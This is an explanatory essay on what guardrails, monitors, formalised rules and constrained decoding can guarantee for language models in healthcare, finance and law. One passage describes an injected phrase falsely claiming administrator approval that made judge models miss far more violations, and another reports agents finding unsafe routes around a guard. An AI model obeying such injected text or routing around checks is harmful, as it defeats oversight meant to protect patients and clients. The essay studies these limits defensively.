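# What rule-based guardrails around language models can guarantee in healthcare, finance and law

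## What these guardrails are and what a guarantee can mean

A large language model is a program that continues text. Organisations in healthcare, finance and law use these models to draft letters, summarise files and answer questions. They also use them as agents, in which the model selects an action, such as querying a database or sending a payment, and other software carries it out. A mistake in these sectors can injure a patient or break the law, so the organisations put guardrails around the model. A guardrail is any mechanism outside the model's training that restricts, checks or blocks what the model outputs or does.

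The word "guardrail" covers very different products. *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2024) reviewed three open-source ones. Llama Guard is itself a language model, which Meta fine-tuned to sort messages into categories the user defines. Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails compares a user's message with stored examples and steers the conversation along a scripted path. Guardrails AI lets a developer specify the structure and types of an answer, checks each answer against that specification, and sends the model a corrective request if the check fails. Of the three, only Guardrails AI relies mainly on a written rule. The paper also observed that guardrails seldom came with provable guarantees. Researchers have since offered several kinds of guarantee, which vary a good deal in value.

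### How a model writes, and why it does not repeat itself

A language model processes a request as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token in its vocabulary, it computes the probability that the token comes next. The software picks one token according to those probabilities and appends it to the text. It then runs the model again on the longer text, and repeats this until the model produces a token that marks the end or the text reaches a length limit. Raising a setting called temperature increases the chance of picking less probable tokens. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable token.

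Even at temperature zero, a language model on a busy server usually does not give repeatable output. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a technical article from an AI company, traces the cause to rounding. Computers round after each addition, so the order in which they add numbers affects the last digits of the sum. A server processes requests in batches, and the size of the batch changes the order of the additions. The load on the server therefore shifts the token probabilities very slightly. Occasionally the shift makes a different token the most probable, and the text differs from that point on. In the company's test, 1,000 identical requests at temperature zero for a text about the physicist Richard Feynman gave 80 different completions. All 1,000 had the same first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York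 City". When the engineers made the order of addition the same for every batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical. In a separate speed test, this change increased the running time from 26 to 42 seconds.

The effect also appears in regulated work. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) examined clinical agents on models that a hospital could run on its own hardware. At temperature zero, the models gave the same completion every time when the server handled one request at a time. With other traffic on the server, four of twelve test conditions returned more than one completion in 20 runs. In *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic*, Suzuki (2026) sent 70 prompts to 14 commercial deployments, five times a day on two days. Each prompt asked whether medical-device documents met a stated requirement. Every deployment's output varied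 for at least one prompt, and twelve deployments changed at least one verdict, for instance from "Satisfied" to "Not satisfied". Eight of the fourteen did not allow temperature to be set to zero. An openly available model that Suzuki ran with a fixed order of addition gave identical output in all 700 runs. That makes an assessment auditable, but as he points out, a reproducible assessment can still be wrong.

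So a good answer today is weak evidence that the model will answer the same request well tomorrow. Any guarantee has to cover whatever the model might write, and it has to come from a component whose behaviour someone can specify.

### Where the four mechanisms act

In retrieval grounding, software fetches documents from a chosen collection before the model writes, adds them to the request and asks the model to answer from them, usually with citations.

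In constrained decoding, before the model picks each token, the software removes those that would break a formal grammar. A validator checks the finished output with a deterministic test (such as a pattern, range or sum), a learned classifier or a second model.

A symbolic rule layer consists of rules written in logic or code and a solver or program that checks the model's claims or proposed actions against them. Such a check is a monitor if it runs on each action before a live system takes it and can block that action.

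### The renewal example

In an invented example, a clinic runs an assistant that drafts prescription renewals. It reads the patient's message and record, then fills in a form with the patient, the drug, the amount per dose and the number of doses per day. The clinic has three written rules.

1. The drug must be on the clinic's permitted list.
2. The daily dose must not exceed the limit for that drug.
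3. No allergy on the patient's record may conflict with the drug.

The policy is the set of drafts that break at least one rule. If the limit is 2,000 mg a day, a draft for 500 mg three times a day satisfies rule 2, but a draft for 500 mg five times a day breaks it and is therefore forbidden. A forbidden draft that the guardrail lets through is a false approval.

### Four kinds of claim

An exact guard blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. The clinic can have one if its records store allergies as codes and it keeps a table of which codes conflict with which drugs. A short program looks up the drug, multiplies the dose by the frequency, compares the result with the limit and checks the table for allergy conflicts. Its verdict applies to the specific draft being checked. *Certified Correctness in Neural Constraint Reasoning Requires Symbolic Integration* (Kong, Zhang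 and Liu, 2026) contrasts this with accuracy, which is an average over many cases, so the user of a model that is right 99.9% of the time has no way to tell whether a particular output is one of the failures.

Even an exact check depends on the facts that the program takes as given. If a patient told a nurse about a reaction to penicillin but nobody recorded it, the draft satisfies rule 3 and still endangers the patient. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) builds its theory on this point, using the example of an assistant that handles email and payments. A program can enforce a cap on daily transfers to one recipient by adding up the amounts, but a ban on emailing personal data to strangers requires a person or a classifier to recognise personal data, and any classifier will sometimes get that wrong.

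Suppose the clinic's older records mention allergies only in free-text notes. The clinic could block every draft for a patient who has such notes and send it to a pharmacist. If every recorded allergy is in either the codes or the notes, this guard is sound, meaning it lets no forbidden draft through. But it also blocks drafts for a patient whose note reads "no known allergies". A guard that blocks everything is also sound, so a claim of soundness means little without a figure for how many permitted outputs the guard lets through.

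A statistical claim gives an error rate under stated conditions. The clinic might have a learned judge read the notes and score each draft for a likely conflict. A conformal method would then use labelled past cases to set the blocking threshold so that the judge misses at most, say, 5% of conflicts on average, if new cases resemble the old ones. The 5% is an average over patients and over possible samples of past cases, so it does not guarantee anything about a particular patient. A judge that blocks everything also satisfies this kind of guarantee. Ray calibrated 23 judges on half of a set with 35 violating items, and at the 5% target all of them blocked everything. This was unavoidable because a 5% conformal bound needs at least 19 violating examples for calibration, and half of 35 is only 17 or 18.

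The weakest claim is that someone tested the guardrail. A clinic's staff might write 500 awkward requests and find that none produces a false approval. Because these are requests the staff thought of, rather than a random sample of real use, the result doesn't support a statistical claim. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) make the same objection to red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system on purpose to find its faults. They say it establishes only "the absence of attacks tried". They trained three classifiers to detect toxic text and took the internal representations (lists of numbers) that each computes for 10,000 harmful examples. They then drew boxes around those representations and calculated the lowest score the classifier gives anywhere inside. All three classifiers had good test scores, but each would pass some points in its boxes as harmless. This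 proves that there are gaps among the representations, but nobody can turn such a point back into a sentence, and some points may match no sentence at all. The classifiers were also small and built on older models, so the experiment is better evidence that a classifier can have gaps despite good test scores than that any product on sale has them.

### When an exact guard can exist

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, work out which policies a guard can enforce without error. They treat the language model as a generator, a computable function that turns a prompt and a random seed into a finite string. The generator is full if it can produce every finite string, given a suitable prompt and seed. A policy is a set of forbidden strings. A guard is a computable function that takes the prompt and the output and either blocks the output or passes it. It is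 sound if it blocks every forbidden output, permissive if it passes every permitted one, and exact if it does both. A policy is decidable if one algorithm can correctly determine, for any string and in finite time, whether that string is forbidden.

Their theorem is that, for a full generator, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable. If the policy is decidable, the algorithm that decides it can serve as the guard. Conversely, suppose we have an exact guard and want to know whether a string *w* is forbidden. We can run the generator on one pair of prompt and seed after another until it produces *w*, which it eventually will because it is full. We then give the guard *w* and the prompt that produced it. The guard is exact, so its verdict is correct, and this procedure therefore decides the policy.

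If the policy is undecidable, every guard is wrong on infinitely many outputs. If there were only finitely many errors, someone could list them in a table and use it to correct the guard. The result would be an algorithm that decides the policy, which cannot exist. A sound guard never passes a forbidden output, so its infinitely many errors are all permitted outputs that it blocks. The same is true when the guard is itself a language model, since a language model is also a computable function.

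Whether a policy is decidable depends on its definition. A list of banned phrases is decidable, and so are the three renewal rules, which need some lookups and a multiplication. A policy that forbids every false statement of arithmetic and no true one is undecidable, by Gödel's incompleteness theorem. A policy that forbids exactly the programs that would at some point perform a given harmful action is also undecidable. Nobody has yet defined which strings "Give no unsafe medical advice" forbids, so the theorem does not show that this policy is undecidable.

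Amer and colleagues note limits to the theorem. Every deployed model stops at some maximum length, so its forbidden outputs form a finite set, which is always decidable, if only by an enormous table. The theorem therefore does not apply to it and an exact guard exists, though for an undecidable policy no general method can construct such guards for every length. It is also not obvious that real models are full. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) prove in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* that common designs can in principle produce any output, but their proof covers networks that take vectors as input and does not ensure that anyone could find the right input in practice.

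The theorem also sets no lower bound on average error. Consider a finite collection of outputs that covers all but one in a thousand of those the model writes in ordinary use. A guard that passes only the permitted outputs in this collection is sound and wrongly blocks at most one output in a thousand. Such a guard exists for any policy, decidable or not, but building it requires knowing which outputs in the collection are permitted. The theorem rules out a general promise to enforce every policy without error in either direction, but it is not evidence that guardrails work badly. It also gives people who write policies a reason to define them by things a program can check.

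### Why a monitor can be exact where a judge of text cannot

No algorithm can read an arbitrary program and determine whether it will ever delete a file. A monitor can easily stop the program when it tries to delete one, because this doesn't require predicting what the program will do. Amer and colleagues prove that an exact monitor exists if and only if an algorithm can decide which sequences of actions are forbidden. When the policy is a fixed list of harmful actions, this only requires comparing the next action with the list. The monitor must see every action and be able to stop any of them.

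In the renewal example, suppose that a prescription can reach the pharmacy only through one function, which takes the patient, the drug, the amount per dose and the doses per day. A monitor on that function applies the three rules to the values it receives. The check does not depend on what the model wrote earlier or what a patient typed to persuade it. If the assistant can also send the pharmacy free-text emails, an instruction such as "same tablets as last spring, but double" bypasses the function, and somebody has to judge what a message means before it goes out. No monitor can exactly enforce an undecidable rule on messages, and if the rule is merely vague, the clinic again has to rely on a fallible judge.

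Ray shows another limit on monitors. A gate that acts before each step can enforce only safety properties, meaning rules whose every violation happens at an identifiable moment. His counterexample is the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. The gate can never detect a violation, because the confirmation may still come, and it cannot reverse a payment that has already gone through. A clinic could not enforce "a blood test must follow every renewal" for the same reason. It could instead write "no further renewal without a blood test since the last renewal", which a monitor can enforce if it has access to the test dates.

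### What to ask of a claimed guarantee

A proof applies to the written policy, which may not capture what the organisation wanted. Realistic policies also grow quickly. The agent policy in *Tether* (2026), a system that checks each action against formal rules, has 24 rules plus numerous allowlists and exemptions. Its developers found such policies error-prone to write, so they used machine-checked proofs to test the rules themselves against seven stated safety properties.

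Guarantees also depend on assumptions. The renewal monitor's guarantee depends on the allergy record being complete, the conflict table being correct and no prescription being able to bypass the monitor. The learned judge's depends, among other things, on next year's patients and notes resembling those in the calibration sample. Any of these assumptions can stop being true even if nobody changes the guardrail.

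A guarantee also depends on who sends the requests, because a rate that a vendor measured on ordinary requests may not hold when someone is trying to get past the guardrail. Ray added a 16-token phrase to the text that his judges read, suggesting that an administrator had already approved the request. At a fixed threshold, the share of violations missed rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of the eleven judges. The phrase cannot affect a program that compares two numbers, but a false number in the record can still make its result wrong.

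The last thing to ask for is how many good outputs the guardrail blocks, and the evidence on how this affects useful work is mixed. In another of Ray's experiments, a gate cut successful attacks on an agent from 4.7% of runs to 0.4%, but it blocked 78% of the agent's calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25% to 18%. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and found no approach that was sound, complete, scalable, faithful to the meaning of the requirement and useful all at once. In a single study it discusses, a guard stopped 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents finished fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. The review gives most of its main findings, including those of this kind, very low certainty. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports instead that small deterministic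 checks on an agent's tool calls and on the state of its database raised the number of tasks completed, because the actions they blocked would have corrupted the data beyond repair.

The difference probably comes from what the guard blocks and what the agent can do afterwards, and a vendor's overall accuracy figure does not measure either. For the renewal assistant, the clinic should ask what share of proper renewals the guard delays, and how long a patient goes without medicine while a draft waits for a pharmacist.

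## Writing the rule so that a computer can check it

A guard can enforce a policy exactly only if a program can decide whether the policy has been followed, but legislators, doctors and compliance departments write their rules for people. Translating those rules into logic or code is called formalisation. In *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization*, Mensfelt, Tena Cucala and colleagues define it as producing a valid formal expression that is equivalent in meaning to the original. They distinguish this equivalence from the computable test that people use in its place, because ordinary language is ambiguous and equivalence is hard even to specify. Language models now do much of the translating, for instance in Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks. Whether a person or a model translates the rule, every later check applies the translation, so even a perfect monitor will enforce the wrong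 policy if the translation is wrong.

### Which rules a program can decide

Rules based on lists, thresholds, deadlines and sums are well suited to formalisation because a program can decide from recorded facts whether they are met. Terms such as "suitable", "reasonable" and "medically necessary" are open-textured, meaning no fixed test settles every case.

Australian copyright law has some rules that a computer can check and others that need human judgment. Copyright lasts for 70 years after the author's death, which is arithmetic, but somebody has to judge whether copying a chapter is a "fair dealing" for research or study. Finance has both kinds too. A Korean firm counts as small or medium-sized only if its total assets are below 500 billion won and its average revenue over three years is within a ceiling for its industry. Banks use this status when they price loans. By contrast, the suitability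 rule of FINRA, which oversees US brokers, requires a reasonable basis to believe that a recommended investment suits the customer.

German hospital regulation combines a threshold and a judgement in one rule. For some procedures, a hospital needs a minimum number of cases a year, such as 50 breast cancer operations in 2024. The hospital forecasts its own number, and the forecast entitles it to perform the procedure unless the insurers have "justified substantial doubts". Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, examined 7,845 of these decisions. Among sites below the threshold with no formal exception, 34% could still perform the procedure in 2021 and 71% in 2023. The phrase "justified substantial doubts" stayed the same, but the rules on applying it changed and hospitals became able to cite the pandemic. A program that used only case counts and formal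 exceptions matched about 90% of the decisions. A program that always output "entitled" would have matched 92% but missed every refusal.

Bae concludes that code can represent the presumption and the procedure but cannot determine whether there is doubt. Similarly, a guard can hold back an investment letter until a named adviser has recorded that the product is suitable, but it can't check whether the adviser was right.

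Numerical rules can leave choices open too. In an experiment that Robohub reported in 2013, 52 programmers each wrote software to enforce speed limits, using sensor data from the same hour-long drive. According to the Oxford Uehiro Centre, the programs issued anywhere from no tickets to a ticket for every sensor reading above the limit. The speed limit did not specify how long a driver had to exceed it to commit an offence, or when one offence ended and another began.

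### From a sentence to a tested rule

Suppose the clinic's dose rule for one drug reads in full: "The daily dose must not exceed 2,000 mg, except that it must not exceed 1,000 mg for a patient with reduced kidney function."

The clinic first chooses variables. Let *a* be the amount per dose in milligrams, *n* the number of doses per day, and *k* true if the patient has reduced kidney function. Each variable needs a definition and a source. For *k*, the clinic must decide which blood test to use, what result counts as reduced function, and what to do if the patient hasn't had the test.

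It then writes the rule together with its exception. A draft is permitted if and only if

(*k* is false and *a* × *n* ≤ 2,000) or (*k* is true and *a* × *n* ≤ 1,000).

If the person writing the rule overlooks the exception, only *a* × *n* ≤ 2,000 remains. The guard would then approve a draft of 500 mg three times a day for a patient with reduced kidney function. It correctly calculates the total as 1,500 mg, but the full rule forbids that dose for this patient.

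Next, the clinic looks for contradictions. It can use a solver, a program that searches for values that make a set of formulas true together or proves that none exist. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (Hall and Eiers, 2026) describes VERIMED, a system that does this for medical devices. A language model translated 64 safety requirements for a haemodialysis machine into formulas. A solver then checked whether all the requirements could hold at once, whether each one's trigger could occur, whether each could be violated, and whether the others already implied it.

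The requirements were consistent, but two were redundant. One of the two required an alarm if the pressure in the venous line fell below its lower limit. Under another requirement, this pressure is always at least 22.5 mmHg above the limit. Taken literally, this means the alarm can never be triggered, and an engineer has to find out whether anyone intended that.

A consistent set of rules can still be wrong. Hall and Eiers also planted one fault at a time in the 64 requirements. One fault reversed the rule that the machine must disconnect and sound an alarm when the dialysis fluid is colder than 33°C. All 64 faulty sets remained consistent. The system found 63 of the faults by comparing each altered requirement with the original, but a team translating a rule for the first time has no trusted formal version to compare it with.

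The clinic therefore also needs test cases, preferably with answers from someone other than the programmer. Bae did this for the Korean definition of a small or medium-sized firm. When the government introduced new size limits in 2015, a transitional provision at the end of the amending decree let firms that had qualified under the old rules keep their status until 31 March 2018. Bae compared his program's results with 10,901 statements by listed firms about their own status. For 2015 to 2017, the program agreed with 83–86% of the statements when it left out the transitional provision and 89–90% when it included it.

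The comparison also tested Bae's reading of a disputed sentence. He had read it to mean that a firm that was still too large in April 2018 lost its status at once. The sentence could also mean that the firm received a further three-year grace period, and Bae found no official ruling on the point. The statements supported his reading in 130 of the 189 cases where the two readings differ. This is evidence of what firms did, but a court might still reject that practice.

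A program can have a high average score even when it lacks a provision. Bae also had language models write programs for US income tax. One model worked from a statute collection that lacked the section on the alternative minimum tax. Its programs matched an established tax calculator on 95% of 2,000 invented returns, but on the 84 returns where this tax was due, they matched only 46% of the time. Tests therefore need to include enough cases of each exception and score each exception separately.

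### Code that a lawyer can read

In the last step, someone who knows the subject reviews the code, so that person has to be able to follow it. Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko designed the programming language in *Catala* (2021) with this in mind. A Catala programmer places each piece of code beside the article of law it implements. The language also follows the way legislators tend to write, with a general rule first and then its exceptions. For the clinic's drug, the general rule would set the limit at 2,000 mg, and a separate exception would lower it to 1,000 mg when *k* is true. If two exceptions apply at once and neither has priority, the program reports an error instead of choosing between them.

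To test whether lawyers could review such code, the Catala team gave a group of French lawyers a two-hour course and showed them code with a deliberate bug. Seven lawyers said they could certify that the code matched the law exactly, and two of those seven spotted the bug. The team found this very encouraging after so little training. But a clinic could not rely on one such review to catch a missing exception.

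Putting a lawyer on the development team is not enough either. In *Code-ifying the Law* (2024), Escher, Bilik and colleagues gave fifteen small teams an excerpt from the US Bankruptcy Code and asked each to build a tool that advises the public. Nine teams had only computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with an upper-level law student. Even the mixed teams' tools mostly gave incorrect advice and made the law stricter than it is, and the participants did not notice the errors. The participants were students under time pressure, so experienced staff may do better, but the results are a good reason to test a tool on cases its makers have not seen.

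Legal errors of this kind in Australia's "robodebt" system led the government to raise hundreds of thousands of false welfare debts, and the resulting settlement was worth more than A$1.8 billion, according to *Encoding legislation* (Witt, Huggins and colleagues, 2023).

### When separate coders translate the same law

Witt and colleagues also measured how closely legally trained people agree when they encode the same text. Three research assistants separately encoded four fair-dealing provisions of the Australian Copyright Act in Defeasible Deontic Logic, a notation for obligations, permissions and prohibitions in which one rule can override another. On average, their encoded rules were 4.27% similar. In the second week, they spent two hours agreeing on key terms before separately encoding three other provisions, and the similarity rose to 57.64%. We can't tell from the experiment how much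 of the rise came from the meeting, because there were only three people and the provisions were different each week. Some of the initial difference was also in naming and structure, and encodings that differ in those ways can still give the same answers.

*By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (Vernie and Grabmair, 2026) avoided that problem by comparing the results that different versions of a rule gave. Nine language models each turned ten provisions of EU law into trees of yes-or-no conditions, one tree per provision. For each pair of trees, a solver listed the combinations of facts on which the two gave different results. About half of the 304 pairs that overlapped enough to compare differed on at least one combination. A language model decided which conditions in different trees meant the same thing, so that count may include some of its mistakes.

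The disagreements had different causes. In one case, eight models split evenly on whether the EU's AI Act prohibits a police system that infers people's race from their faces. Four treated an exception in the Act as covering any use in law enforcement, while the other four applied it only to lawfully acquired data. Legal commentators also disagree about this clause. In another, a model wrongly required two conditions where a directive on unfair contract terms needs only one of them.

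When a rule is ambiguous, somebody has to choose a reading before it can be coded, and a programmer usually has no authority to make that choice. In New South Wales, the law on counting votes did not make clear which transfer of votes was the "last" one. Coppola's *One Vote, Several Parliaments* (2026) recounts how certified counting software implemented a defective reading and changed the result of a council election. *Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles* (2025) adds that a description of how the software works does not reveal why the coder chose one interpretation over another. An organisation should therefore record each disputed reading, the reason for it and the person who approved it.

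Even that person's answer may be provisional. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) points out that only courts can give an authentic interpretation, and that they do so only for provisions that come up in a dispute.

### What agreement between translations proves

Few rules have an official formal version to check a translation against, so researchers often compare translations with each other. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, tested round-trip checking on 150 rules from the Texas Transportation Code and 77 from the Parks and Wildlife Code. In this method, a model translates a rule into a formula. It then translates the formula back into English in a separate call, without seeing the original rule, and translates that English into a second formula. A solver checks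 whether the two formulas are equivalent. If they are not, a model identifies the step that went wrong and the system repairs it, in up to three rounds.

Between 45% and 66% of the rules passed before any repair, depending on the model and the legal code, and 78% to 86% passed after repair. When Claude Opus 4.6 diagnosed the errors in GPT-5.2's translations, 91% of the traffic rules and 95% of the wildlife rules passed.

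To test whether a pass indicated a faithful translation, Amrollahi and colleagues had a separate language model compare each original rule with its English reconstruction. Across all the methods they tried, the model flagged a serious change of meaning in 16% of the rules that passed and 28% of those that failed. A pass is therefore some evidence of a faithful translation, but the comparing model is unreliable on legal text, so the 16% is not an error rate.

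The system failed to repair 26 of the rules. The causes included exceptions and thresholds that depend on another variable, and the clinic's kidney rule has both.

That rule also shows how a wrong translation can pass the check. If the model drops the exception and writes *a* × *n* ≤ 2,000, the English reconstruction will be "The daily dose must not exceed 2,000 mg", and translating that back will give *a* × *n* ≤ 2,000 again. The solver will correctly prove that the two formulas are equivalent, but the exception was lost in the first step and no later step could restore it. Newer models may drop fewer exceptions, but the check would still not detect the ones they drop.

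Having two models translate the original rule separately and comparing the results is more likely to expose the omission. How much more likely depends on whether the models make the same mistakes. Suppose each model drops an exception in 10% of rules. If their errors are independent, both drop it in 1% of rules, but if both fail on the same awkward sentences, the figure could be as high as 10%. Models from different companies can make the same mistakes. Vernie and Grabmair found two that had turned a default case in the directive on unfair terms into a full definition, and comparing their translations could not have revealed the error.

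Disagreement between translations is often more informative than agreement, since it points to a particular sentence and case. When VERIMED translated each of 64 haemodialysis requirements five times, 12 produced formulas that were not equivalent. For example, two requirements set limits for detecting air in the blood line at flows of "0 to 200 mL/min" and "200 to 400 mL/min", so it was unclear which limit applied at exactly 200. The solver found that value, and the model rewrote the text to specify which limit applied. After such rewriting, all 12 requirements gave consistent translations. Someone who knows the machine must still confirm that the new wording gives the right limit at 200.

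### When the rule changes

A correct translation becomes wrong when the law changes, and how quickly varies widely. Bae calculated the tax on his invented US returns under the previous year's law, and the tax differed by at least 1% on half of them. In Korea, applying the higher revenue ceilings of 2025 to 2015 through 2023 changed only 3.5% of decisions about firm size.

A system that always loads the newest document can apply the wrong figures. The US tax authority, for example, publishes each year's amounts in the preceding autumn, so the system will apply them too early. The German hospital rules avoid this problem because the current text still lists the thresholds for earlier years.

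The software also ages. France calculates income tax with an algorithm written in a custom language from 1990. *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* reports that the algorithm has become increasingly hard to maintain and uses improvised workarounds to handle recent changes in the law.

The clinic should store every version of its rules with the dates it applied, and rerun its test cases after each change. A solver can also compare the old and new versions and list the cases whose outcome differs. Vernie and Grabmair suggest this use for amended statutes. If the clinic lowers a dose limit in May, the list should contain only drafts with doses between the two limits. The clinic will still need the old version to investigate a complaint about a renewal from March.

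## Restricting what the model can write

Once the clinic has put its rules in a form that a program can check, it can use constrained decoding to apply some of them while the model is still writing. The method suits text that another program will read, such as the renewal form. *ExtractBench* (2026), a benchmark for extracting data from documents, reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all offer it as a "structured output" mode.

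### One token at a time

The developer first describes the permitted texts. For a form, the usual tool is JSON Schema, a standard language for describing JSON texts, which store data as named fields. The clinic's schema might require a drug field containing a name from the permitted list and an amount field containing 250, 500 or 1,000. Software turns the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that generates only the permitted texts.

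Suppose the model has filled in the form as far as the first digit of the amount, a 5. The software then goes through four steps.

1. It works out which tokens keep the text completable, meaning that some continuation would still produce a permitted text. The 5 can only become 500, so the tokens "0" and "00" qualify and a comma does not.
2. It sets the probability of every other token to zero, which is called masking.
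3. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum so that they add up to 1 again.
4. It picks a token according to the new probabilities and returns to step 1.

Let *p*(*v*) be the model's probability for token *v*, and let *A* be the set of tokens that keep the text completable. The masked distribution, as Alpay and Senturk (2026), in *Attention Meets Reachability*, define it, is

*q*(*v*) = *p*(*v*) / (the sum of *p*(*w*) over all *w* in *A*) if *v* is in *A*, and *q*(*v*) = 0 otherwise.

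The end-of-text marker belongs to *A* only when the text is already complete, so every text that reaches this marker is permitted.

### Soundness and completeness

*ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defines two properties of the check in step 1. The check is sound if every unfinished text it accepts can be completed, and complete if it accepts every unfinished text that can be completed. Constrained decoding as a whole is sound if every text it returns satisfies the constraint, and complete if every text that satisfies the constraint has a probability above zero of being returned.

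The algorithm also tests the finished text before returning it, so it is sound even if the check in step 1 is not. An unsound check only wastes time, by letting the model continue drafts that cannot become permitted texts. An incomplete check is worse because it rules out permitted texts without anyone noticing.

Full completeness often fails in practice. For example, software that always picks the most probable token can return only one text. Nagy and colleagues therefore prove a weaker result for two common sampling methods, which pick at random from the most probable tokens. If the check is complete, any permitted text that the model could have produced without constraints is at least as probable with them. This result covers only texts that the schema permits, and the schema may exclude the right answer.

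### A form with no way to decline

Suppose a patient asks the clinic for "more of the same tablets", and the record does not show which strength she takes. When the model reaches the amount field, it gives "cannot determine" a probability of 0.70, "5 mg" 0.20 and "10 mg" 0.10. (Real answers usually take several tokens, but the arithmetic is easier to follow if each is one token.)

If the schema permits only amounts, the mask removes "cannot determine". The other two probabilities add up to 0.30, so "5 mg" rises to 0.20 / 0.30 = 0.67 and "10 mg" to 0.10 / 0.30 = 0.33. The model now always states a dose, although it would have declined in 70% of cases without the mask. The finished form looks the same as one for a patient with a complete record. Both doses may well be within the limit for the drug, in which case the form would pass the clinic's three rules.

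Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove a theorem that shows when this happens. The theorem assumes that the prompt and the model's reasoning stay the same and that the schema permits the correct answer. Masking then divides that answer's probability by the sum from step 3, once for each token. These sums are never more than 1, so the probability can only stay the same or rise. If the patient's tablets are 5 mg and the record shows it, masking helps by raising the probability of that answer from 0.20 to 0.67. If the record does not establish the strength, the correct answer is "cannot determine", and masking reduces its probability from 0.70 to zero.

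The solution is to keep "cannot determine" in the schema as a permitted value for every field the model might be unable to fill. In this example, the mask then removes nothing, and the probabilities stay at 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. The clinic's software must also send any form containing that value to a pharmacist instead of substituting a default dose. The prompt should mention the option too. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) excluded masks used without a description of the format in the prompt from its experiments, because that combination produced incoherent text.

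Including the option in the schema doesn't ensure that the model will use it. If the model is wrongly confident that the tablets are 5 mg, it will write "5 mg" under either schema.

### What a valid form guarantees

If the schema lists the permitted drugs, the form cannot name any other drug, which enforces the clinic's first rule exactly. The daily dose limit is harder to enforce because JSON Schema cannot multiply two fields. The clinic can instead list the permitted combinations of amount and number of doses. With three amounts (250, 500 and 1,000 mg) and one to six doses a day, there are 18 combinations, and 12 of them stay within 2,000 mg a day. For a patient with reduced kidney function, whose limit is 1,000 mg a day, the software would load a list of seven. When a list becomes too long to manage easily, it is simpler to check the product after the model has finished.

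These restrictions don't show that a value is true. The schema permits 500 mg twice a day even if the doctor prescribed 250 mg or the patient no longer needs the drug.

Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, gave five small models 14 tasks, such as reading a receipt or calling a function, and measured form and content separately. Without constraints, between 79% and 100% of each model's outputs matched the schema. All outputs matched when constrained by either of two open-source tools, Outlines and XGrammar. Content also improved, because some errors were only errors of form. Two models had been writing prices as text instead of numbers, and once the constraints forced them to write numbers, every value was right.

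Other errors remained. One task called for a web search and then an email, but the smallest model wrote only the search. The output was still valid because the schema required only one action. Another model included both actions, but the body of its email contained only "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." Larger models make fewer errors like these, but a mask would not stop the ones they do make.

Not all benchmarks for structured output check whether the values are right. JSONSchemaBench tests how many of about 10,000 real-world schemas a decoding tool can handle and how fast, but not the accuracy of the values. A vendor's 100% score on this kind of test therefore does not show that the values are accurate. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) scores the accuracy of each value as well as compliance with the schema.

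### Where the formal guarantee has gaps

The proof of soundness covers only texts that reach the end marker. Developers usually set a length limit, and if the model reaches it mid-form, the software returns a fragment that no program can read. An ordinary mask doesn't prevent this, because it checks whether the text can still be completed but not how many tokens that would take. The model can keep opening nested lists, which the mask permits, without ever closing them.

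*Stay Within Your Bounds* (Collura, Tit and colleagues, 2026) presents SWYB, a decoder that takes the remaining length into account. Before the model starts writing, SWYB analyses the grammar and calculates a number of tokens that is enough to finish from each state the text can be in. As the model writes, SWYB rules out any token that would leave fewer tokens than that number. In one of the paper's examples, a permitted text consists of balanced brackets followed by an "x", and the limit is three tokens. After one opening bracket, two tokens remain. A second opening bracket would leave only one, but finishing would then take three, so SWYB rules it out and the text can only become "()x". If the initial analysis finds a way to finish within the limit, SWYB always returns a valid text; otherwise, it reports that it can't certify one.

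On 100 JSON tasks with a limit of 120 tokens, all of SWYB's outputs matched the schema for each of three models. For one of them, Llama-3.1-8B, 57% of outputs matched without constraints, and 79% to 90% matched with five rival decoders. SWYB took about 4 seconds per output, while the rivals took 1.6 to 5.6 seconds.

The comparison probably overstates what planning ahead contributes. When Collura and colleagues raised the limit to 4,096 tokens for four of the rivals, their output still matched the schema only 83% to 91% of the time. One of them, SynCode, returned valid JSON every time but broke the schema in 17% of cases. A decoder that fully enforced the schema could not return valid JSON that broke it, so at least part of the gap must come from what the rival tools enforced. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) measured this effect on the same 100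 tasks. A grammar made from each task's schema gave significantly better results than a general JSON grammar, which did better than no constraint.

SWYB also shows that validity can be a poor measure of quality. In another test, models wrote database queries in SQL. With Llama-3.1-8B, all of SWYB's queries were valid, but only 61% returned the right result. When Collura and colleagues made the decoder follow one candidate text instead of four, and switched off its preference for tokens that bring the text closer to completion, every query was still valid but only 22% were right. With fewer candidates, the grammar more often forced a token to which the model gave a low probability.

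A second gap arises because grammars describe characters or whole symbols, while a model writes tokens that may straddle two symbols. In the amount field, a token "00," would finish the number and also start the next part of the form. A tool that checks only the beginning of such a token may let an invalid ending through. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (Li, Rahili and Zhao, 2025) reports this fault in an earlier method. Its decoder drops such a token but stores the part that fits, then requires the next token to begin with that part, a technique called token healing.

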